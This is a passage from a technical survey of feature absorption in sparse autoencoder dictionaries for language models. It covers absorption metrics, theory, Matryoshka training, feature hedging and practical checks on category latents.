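$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i \, d_i \cdot q, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i \, d_i \cdot q, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

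The score is zero if the main latents account for all of the state's component along $q$. A dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the state at "Paris" has a component of 10 along a city probe, of which the city latent adds 3 and the Paris latent adds 6. The score is $6/(3+6) \approx 0.67$. The earlier measure would count no absorption here, because the city latent fires. Karvonen and colleagues report that in some dictionaries most cases of absorption are partial, shared between several latents, or both.

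The revised measure may instead overestimate absorption. With the published settings, it counts every active latent that adds a positive amount along $q$ as absorbing, however small the amount, and ignores latents that add a negative amount. Suppose the total along $q$ is 11, of which the main latent adds 10. Dozens of unrelated latents overlap slightly with $q$ by chance, and their positive contributions sum to 5 and their negative ones to −4. The score is $5/15 \approx 0.33$ although no latent has absorbed the concept. Comparing scores between dictionaries with a similar L0 is therefore safer than relying on their absolute values.

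By this measure, absorption increased with width in all seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. It decreased as L0 rose. The letter task has since become the standard test. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate a new design.

### Whether a general latent can survive

The arithmetic for Paris suggests that a general latent and a specific one should never fire together if one always implies the other. Dorrell proves a version of this for any dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, without assuming that the data consist of neat features. The proof assumes that each latent's activation can take its best value on every token, which a real encoder only approximates.

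Suppose a dictionary has a latent for dogs and a latent for labradors, and the labrador latent fires only on tokens where the dog latent also fires. Let $z$ be the labrador latent's activation, $\bar z$ its average over all tokens, and $\theta$ the angle between the two decoder directions. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is at a minimum of the loss, then $-\cos\theta$ lies between the smallest and the largest value of

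$$\frac{z}{\bar z} - 1$$

on the tokens where the dog latent is silent. The labrador latent never fires on those tokens, so $z = 0$ and the expression always equals −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that the two latents have the same direction. Any other nested pair can be changed in a way that lowers the loss. If the dog latent is silent on labradors, however, the expression is large on those tokens and the condition holds for almost any angle, so absorption is stable.

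Dorrell tested the condition on a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among the 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it on text like the dictionary's training data. This is weak evidence that absorption is widespread. The average $\bar z$ is tiny for a latent that rarely fires, so the pairwise condition holds if the specific latent fires even once without the general one. For example, a Paris latent and a city latent would satisfy the condition even if the city latent failed to fire on only one mention of Paris in a million. Some pairs violated the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on code, which are unlike the training text.

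How many members of a category are present at once also matters. *HiPACE* (2026) compares a dictionary that has only a general latent with one that has only specific latents, using a count penalty. Suppose $k$ members of the category are present, and the part specific to each has length $\alpha$. The specific latents cost $\lambda k$. The general latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper if

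$$\alpha^2 \leq \lambda \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The last token of a name usually refers to one thing, so $k = 1$ and the right-hand side is zero. If the dictionary has a specific latent for that thing, using it always gives a lower loss than using a general one. A vector that summarises a whole article about European cities has a larger $k$, which favours a general latent.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about wide dictionaries. In their theory, a dictionary can use up to a set number of latents per input without further penalty. They prove that such a dictionary still prioritizes common features when some features imply others, so a large enough one has latents for both the general and the specific features. A general latent that splits as the dictionary grows should therefore reappear at a larger width. They call this mesoscale splitting.

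The two theories differ mainly in how they treat sparsity. An L1 penalty grows with every activation, so merging the city direction into the Paris latent always lowers the loss. With a fixed limit on the number of active latents, merging lowers the loss only if the limit is too tight for all the features present. The BatchTopK experiment fits this account because its limit of 2 was just below the average of 2.14 features per sample, and so does the finding that absorption decreases as L0 rises. This suggests that researchers who want an intact city latent should avoid a very low L0, even if the shorter lists of latents are easier to read.

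It is hard to refute Peng and colleagues' theory with the letter results. Absorption grew with width up to 65,000 latents, but 65,000 could be one of the middle widths at which the theory predicts that general latents disappear, since no one knows how many features Gemma 2 2B has.

### Evidence from entities and their categories

There seems to be no published absorption rate for cities and countries, people and professions, or any other named entities at the subject token of a language model. Karvonen and colleagues give India and Asia, pigs and mammals, and red and colour as examples of pairs that should lead to absorption, but they did not measure them.

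Peng and colleagues ran the closest test. They checked three hierarchies (geography, species and prefixes) in their dictionaries for embedding models, which ranged in width from 512 to 131,072. At every level of all three hierarchies, recovery was best at a width of about 65,000 or 131,000. In some cases, recovery of a general concept fell as the dictionary grew and then rose again, as the theory predicts.

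This result is encouraging for category latents, but the best recovery of "city" could still leave out the best-known cities. The result also depends on how recovery is measured. The theory measures it both by whether a latent's direction is close to the feature's and by whether its firing matches the feature's presence, using F1. Absorption leaves the city latent's decoder direction unchanged, so comparing directions would not detect it. One vector for a whole text may also cover several places, so general latents may do better on such vectors than at the end of a single name.

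In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of dictionary on vectors from image models and grouped the latents into hierarchies, such as birds, then chickens, then roosters and hens. In ordinary TopK dictionaries the groups made sense, but specific latents rarely fired together with their general latent. When both did fire, the general latent tended to fire more weakly as the specific one fired more strongly, an effect the paper calls soft absorption. The researchers have no ground truth for which concepts are in an image, and none of the latents they describe stands for a particular person or place.

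Entity latents do not always absorb category latents completely. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent and the landmarks latent both fired on "Bridge", and the landmarks latent ranked fifth. Partial absorption could have weakened the landmarks latent, but testing this would require comparing its activation on "Bridge" with its activation on landmarks that have no latents of their own.

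### Why common names should be missing

The arithmetic and the letter results suggest that category latents would miss common names more often than rare ones, although no one has tested this. An entity latent can absorb a category only if the dictionary has a latent for that entity, and dictionaries learn latents for common names first. A city latent should therefore fire reliably on obscure towns and miss many of the cities that people mention most.

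Recall measured on a list of entities could be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a list contains 500 cities, and the 100 most common have their own latents. The city latent fires on only 10 of these 100 but on 360 of the other 400, so its recall on the list is $370/500 = 0.74$. If the 100 common cities account for 80% of city mentions in ordinary text, its recall per mention is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. A researcher who tests the latent on a list drawn from a database would measure a recall of 0.74, while a user who runs it on news articles would get 0.26.

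The pattern could fail for several reasons. A higher L0 may let both latents fire, and the latent for an ambiguous name may absorb only part of the city direction. The model may also represent "city" less strongly for famous cities than for obscure ones, in which case the city latent would miss them even without absorption. Comparing the city latent's recall with a probe's, separately for names with and without their own latents, would distinguish these explanations. Repeating this in dictionaries of several widths would show whether the city latent stops firing on a city at the width where that city first gets its own latent.

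### Using a category latent

Because of absorption, a category latent's failure to fire is only weak evidence that the category is absent. A name that activates the city latent is probably a city, but a name that doesn't may be a city with its own latent. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about uses where a missed case has serious consequences, such as detecting bias or deception. Adding the absorbing latents to the detector would help, but the researcher has to find them first, and there may be one for every common member of the category. If labelled examples are available, a probe is simpler.

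Absorption makes circuits, which explain an output by the latents that contribute to it, larger and harder to interpret. A researcher might find a Paris latent in one prompt and a London latent in the next, rather than one city latent that explains how the model handles every city. Ablating the city latent at "Paris" would change nothing because it is already at zero, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that Paris is a city. The Paris latent contains the city component, along with everything else it adds.

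Steering by replacement has the same weakness. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B gave for a word by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual activation. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, with the narrower dictionaries and an L0 between 75 and 150. But it changed some words completely and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, since setting the S latent to zero leaves the S component of the "short" latent in place.

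### Checking a latent for holes

The most direct check for absorption compares the category latent with a probe trained on the same states. For a city latent, the researcher lists the names that the probe classifies as cities but the latent does not fire on, then looks at which other latents fire on them. A name counts as absorbed only if another latent supplies the missing part of the city direction. If none does, the city latent's threshold may be too high, or the dictionary may not have captured the city information at that name.

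This second step matters because a miss is often not absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines letter latents in many dictionaries, 31 of which had absorbing latents. The absorption rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the share of a letter's words that the main latent missed, but 0.95 with the share it missed while another latent associated with the letter fired. Each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the words that the main latent missed, so finding one absorbing latent leaves most of the misses unexplained.

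The same analysis found that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents in these dictionaries fired only on words where its general latent also fired, and concluded that absorption is an overlap between two separate concepts. At least part of this result follows from how absorption works, because an absorbing latent fires on words that the general latent misses. The concepts may still be nested, as Paris and city are, even when the latents are not.

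A check that needs no labels compares encoders with decoders. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the Paris latent's decoder is $p + \delta c$ and the city latent has an encoder of $c - \delta p$ and a decoder of $c$. Therefore

$$d_{\text{city}} \cdot d_{\text{Paris}} = \delta, \qquad w_{\text{city}} \cdot d_{\text{Paris}} = \delta - \delta = 0$$

The Paris latent adds an amount $\delta$ of the city direction to the reconstruction, but the city latent's encoder doesn't respond at all to the Paris latent's direction. Two latents are a candidate for absorption if their decoders clearly overlap but the more general latent's encoder doesn't respond to the other's direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry but caution that it can have other causes. The overlap may also be small in a real dictionary, as the 0.12 for "short" shows, so each candidate still needs a test on actual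 names.

Another option is to measure how often the city latent fires when the Paris latent does, and whether the two activations rise together, as Grandien and colleagues do. The second measure can reveal partial absorption. Neither can find a fully absorbed pair on its own, because the two latents look unrelated if the city latent never fires on "Paris". The researcher therefore has to start from a list of entities and their categories. Recording the city latent's activation on each name is also better than recording only whether it fires. A city latent that averages 10 on small towns and 2 on Paris, London and Tokyo has perfect recall on all of them, but it is missing most of the city direction at the three best-known names.

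## Training dictionaries that keep their category latents

An ordinary dictionary absorbs "city" into its Paris latent because this reconstructs the state equally well with one active latent instead of two. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the reconstruction term so that the loss increases when the city latent fails to fire on Paris.

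### Nested prefixes

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but the order of its latents matters. Training uses several prefixes of the list of latents, each containing the one before. The main dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, has 65,536 latents. Its prefixes are the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then the whole list. Each training step works as follows:

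1. Compute the activations of all latents and keep only the highest, as in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary.
2. Reconstruct each state from the first 2,048 latents alone and record the squared error.
3. Add the next group of latents and record the error again, until the reconstruction includes all of them.
4. Add up the five errors.

If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes, the loss is

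$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard extra term that keeps latents from dying. A latent among the first 2,048 affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only one. Directions that help on many tokens therefore lower the loss most in an early position, so general concepts tend to end up there.

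In the Paris example, the state at "Paris" is $c + p$, where $c$ is the city direction and $p$ is specific to Paris. Suppose the first prefix contains only the city latent and the second adds the Paris latent:

| Squared error on "Paris" | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| City latent alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary dictionary's loss includes only the second row, where the two arrangements tie. In the first row, the absorbed city latent does not fire, and the Paris latent cannot reconstruct the missing part because it is outside the prefix.

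Nested prefixes discourage absorption but don't rule it out. In a version with an L1 penalty on every prefix, the loss on "Paris" is $1 + 3\lambda$ with separate latents and $2 + 1.41\lambda$ with absorption, so absorption again has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.63. Nested prefixes also help only when a cut-off falls between the two latents. If the city latent and the Paris latent were both among the first 2,048, every prefix would contain both, and absorption would again add no reconstruction error.

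This may be why the number of prefixes matters. When Bussmann and colleagues used three prefixes instead of five, absorption got worse and the dictionary behaved more like an ordinary one. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but the latents were harder to explain and the model predicted text less accurately from the reconstructions.

### Results against ordinary dictionaries

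In one of their examples, they trained ordinary dictionaries of several widths on a small model of children's stories. The dictionary with 300 latents has a latent that fires on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", because a separate Lily latent fires there. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents has latents for Lily and Sue as well as a latent for female names that still covers both. This is a single example, and "Lily" in these stories is a common first name rather than a particular person.

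On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka dictionaries with six other designs on the first-letter task. At an L0 of 40, the results for Matryoshka and for BatchTopK, which is otherwise the same design, were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the states explained | 72% | 70% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since the dictionary can no longer use absorption to reduce the number of active latents. Training also took about 50% longer. When the model ran on the reconstructions instead of the original states, its predictions were about as good as with other designs' reconstructions at higher L0, but somewhat worse at low L0.

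The decoder directions in Matryoshka dictionaries also had less in common than those in BatchTopK dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs, which approximate each latent's direction using a few shared parts, on dictionaries of 36,864 latents. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. This share grew with width for the BatchTopK dictionaries but stayed about the same for the Matryoshka ones. A Matryoshka latent for Einstein should therefore contain less of "German" and "scientist" than a BatchTopK one, although the shared part is still large.

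*SAEBench* includes RAVEL, on which Matryoshka dictionaries scored best, and a test of whether a dictionary can separate two properties that a classifier has learned to confuse. For example, the classifier may treat "nurse" as a sign that a person is female. The researchers zero the few latents most associated with gender and measure how well the classifier then recognises professions. The classifier improves most if gender has its own latents. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs beat the others by 30–40% on this test and on absorption.

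Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka dictionaries were often no better than other designs. They also had no advantage on the gender test in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker representation of such concepts. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between designs in models that play chess and Othello, where the correct features are known.

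Studies disagree about whether Matryoshka latents are easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues found that a language model could explain them about as well as BatchTopK latents. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Matryoshka dictionaries with ordinary ones cut down to their most important latents. The Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their latents were less interpretable. Peter and Søgaard used an early layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained on 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as Bussmann and colleagues.

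### The price of a narrow prefix

The first prefix is in effect a very narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries are prone to feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that if a dictionary has a latent for one concept but none for a related one, the existing latent takes on part of the missing concept.

Suppose a narrow dictionary has a city latent but no latent for "capital". The state at a capital is $c + k$, and at any other city it is $c$, leaving aside what is specific to each. Let $s$ be the share of city mentions that are capitals. If the latent's encoder and decoder both point along $c + \varepsilon k$, scaled to length one, the average squared error on cities is

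$$E(\varepsilon) = 1 + s - \frac{1 + 2s\varepsilon + s\varepsilon^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

For $s = 0.2$, a pure city latent ($\varepsilon = 0$) has an error of 0.200. The error is lowest, at 0.153, when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.24. The tilted latent is slightly wrong on every city, but it recovers part of what it would otherwise miss at every capital, which lowers the squared error overall. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because the tilt does not make the latent fire on more tokens.

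Chanin and colleagues found the same tilt in training. They built artificial data from two features at right angles. The second appeared only when the first did, in 20% of those cases. They then trained a dictionary with a single latent on this data. The latent's encoder and decoder pointed mostly along the first feature, but both also had a component along the second that was about a quarter as large.

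For small $s$, the best $\varepsilon$ is roughly equal to $s$, so a city that accounts for 1% of city mentions would tilt the latent by only about 1%. Any one narrow concept tilts the latent only slightly, but broad ones such as "capital" or "in Europe" tilt it more.

Hedging can occur even when neither concept implies the other. When the second feature could also appear alone but was more common alongside the first, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent took on a negative component of the second, and a stronger penalty did not help. City names and people's names largely exclude each other, so a city latent in a very narrow dictionary could point slightly away from "person".

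To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens and added 64 new latents to a copy of it. They then trained both on the same further 250 million tokens. If the old latents contained pieces of missing concepts, the new latents should take over those pieces, so the old latents' decoder directions should change along the new ones. They measured this change and subtracted the change along 64 random directions. Comparing decoders distinguishes hedging from absorption because absorption doesn't change the general latent's decoder.

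In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, across dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it had not quite disappeared at 65,536. L0 made little difference by comparison. In a separate test, one latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent fired on HTML code that loads style sheets, and the old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an attribute used in such code. This fits the theory's prediction that a specific concept leaves a more general latent once it has a latent of its own.

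### Balancing absorption and hedging

Absorption and hedging change the general latent's encoder in opposite ways. Absorption gives the city latent an encoder like $c - p$, while hedging gives it one like $c + \varepsilon p$. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to cancel one against the other by giving each prefix's error its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

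The test used artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, and the first prefix had one latent. The general latent showed absorption with a weight of 0, which gives an ordinary dictionary. It showed hedging with a very large weight and was nearly perfect with a weight of 0.25.

For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five prefixes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest has about 0.32 times the weight of the largest. These dictionaries did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka ones on splitting and on two tests of whether latents match and separate concepts, and absorption stayed low. On the gender test, however, scores kept improving as the small prefixes gained weight, which the researchers could not explain.

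Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and found that they made absorption worse. But they weighted each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it adds, which gives the smallest of their five standard prefixes about a seventeenth of the weight of the largest. Reducing the smaller prefixes' weights less sharply seems to keep most of the benefit. No single set of weights can suit every concept, and Chanin and colleagues suggest giving each latent its own set.

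### Penalties on overlapping directions

Another approach keeps an ordinary dictionary and penalises decoder directions that point in similar ways. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds to the reconstruction error the term

$$\lambda \sum_{i > j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

In the Paris example, the absorbing Paris latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the city latent, so the pair adds $0.5\lambda$ to the loss, while separate latents at right angles add nothing. The penalty is much weaker on absorption in real dictionaries. In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for "short" that absorbed "starts with S" had a similarity of 0.12 with the letter's direction. Squaring this gives a penalty of about $0.014\lambda$, roughly 1/35 of the penalty in the Paris example.

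OrtSAE uses a similar penalty, but Levinson points out that, unlike his own, it treats every pair of latents alike, whether or not one of them is a combination of others. *C²R* instead penalises inconsistency across samples, and compares this approach with OrtSAE, Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries. The *C²R* dictionaries had the lowest absorption of the four and the lowest average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, though OrtSAE's similarity was only slightly higher. The ranking held on a model with 8 billion parameters. OrtSAE's training loss directly penalises similar directions, so its good similarity score is weak evidence that its latents are single concepts.

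### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) divides the latents into a top level and a lower level. A separate loss term, with a weight of 0.1, measures how well the top level alone reconstructs the state, so the top level acts much like a first prefix. The loss also pushes each top-level encoder to be orthogonal to the other top-level decoders. This condition would not prevent absorption by itself, because the absorbing pair in the Paris example meets it exactly, with the city encoder $c - p$ orthogonal to the Paris decoder $c + p$. Preventing absorption would therefore depend on keeping "Paris" on a lower level than "city".

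*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the ordinary encoder, which scores all latents at once, with one based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit. It picks one latent, subtracts its contribution from the state, and picks the next from what remains. At "Paris" it could pick "city" first and then a latent for whatever sets Paris apart from other cities. But if the dictionary already has a latent for $c + p$, that latent matches the state best, and picking it leaves nothing for the city latent to represent. The method therefore suits a hierarchy that the dictionary has already learned, but in this simple case it does nothing to stop the dictionary from learning the absorbed version.

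### Distilling a core of latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, look for latents that remain useful when training starts again. They begin with a Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and repeat a cycle:

1. Score each latent in the smallest prefix by its activation times the effect of its direction on the model's next-token loss, taking the 99th percentile over many tokens.
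2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Train a new dictionary from scratch, copying only the core latents' encoder directions and holding them fixed.

After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New dictionaries trained around these 197 reportedly did better than standard Matryoshka dictionaries on several *SAEBench* measures.

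In the main version, the limit on active latents does not apply to the core. A city latent in the core could fire on "Paris" without counting toward the limit, which removes the reason for absorption. This exemption also complicates the comparison, because a dictionary with a target L0 of 40 has about 40 active latents outside the core, plus however many of the 197 core latents fire, so Martin-Linares and Ling also tested a version with a limited core. With only 197 latents, the core could hold some broad categories but hardly any entity latents.

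### Open dictionaries trained this way

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, is probably the largest open collection of dictionaries with Matryoshka training. The team used a version of the Matryoshka loss because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption (Google DeepMind, 2025, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). The collection covers every layer of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). At four layers of each model, the residual stream dictionaries come in four widths, from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. For one combination of width and L0, the collection also includes dictionaries trained with different random seeds, so readers can check whether a latent for a particular city recurs.

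The *SAEBench* dictionaries are also public. They include Matryoshka and ordinary designs trained on the same text, so they are useful for comparing the two on a set of names.

### Working with an ordinary dictionary

Many published dictionaries, including the first Gemma Scope, were not trained this way. If a dictionary comes in several widths, comparing them can reveal what the wider ones have absorbed. Bussmann and colleagues do this by linking a latent $A$ in a narrower dictionary to a latent $B$ in a wider one. They take the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations over the tokens where $B$ fires, multiply it by the ratio of $B$'s maximum activation to $A$'s, and link the two if the result is above 0.6.

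This can find absorbed pairs that co-firing within one dictionary misses, because the narrow dictionary has no Paris latent and its city latent still fires on "Paris". For example, the city latent might always fire at 8 on "Paris" and reach a maximum of 10 on other cities. If the wide dictionary's Paris latent always fires at 9, the similarity is 1 and the result is 0.9. Hedging is severe at 4,096 latents and below, so a dictionary of about 16,000 latents is a safer starting point than the narrowest one available.

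The linked latents can then serve as one group that fires when any member does. In the earlier invented example, the city latent fired on only 26% of city mentions because it missed most of the 100 best-known cities. Suppose each of those cities has a latent that fires on 95% of the city's mentions, and that their mention counts follow Zipf's law. Adding the latents for the ten most mentioned cities raises the group's recall to about 64%, and adding all 100 raises it to at least 94%. The first few additions help most, so even a partial group is useful.

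For interventions, the group needs more care, because ablating the Paris latent removes everything the dictionary knows about Paris. To remove only "city", a researcher can subtract each member's component along a city probe's direction $q$, which has length one:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \sum_{i \in \text{group}} f_i \,(d_i \cdot q)\, q$$

Before trusting the label "city", the researcher should use the same probe to measure the recall of the latent or group, separately for common and rare names. If recall is poor, a dictionary with a higher L0 may do better. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks, while Google DeepMind suggests 30 to 60 for most uses of Gemma Scope 2.

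Good scores on other tests cannot replace this check. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A latent can also pass an F1 threshold while missing many cases. *Tree SAE* counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4, which a latent with perfect precision can achieve while missing almost three-quarters of the cases.
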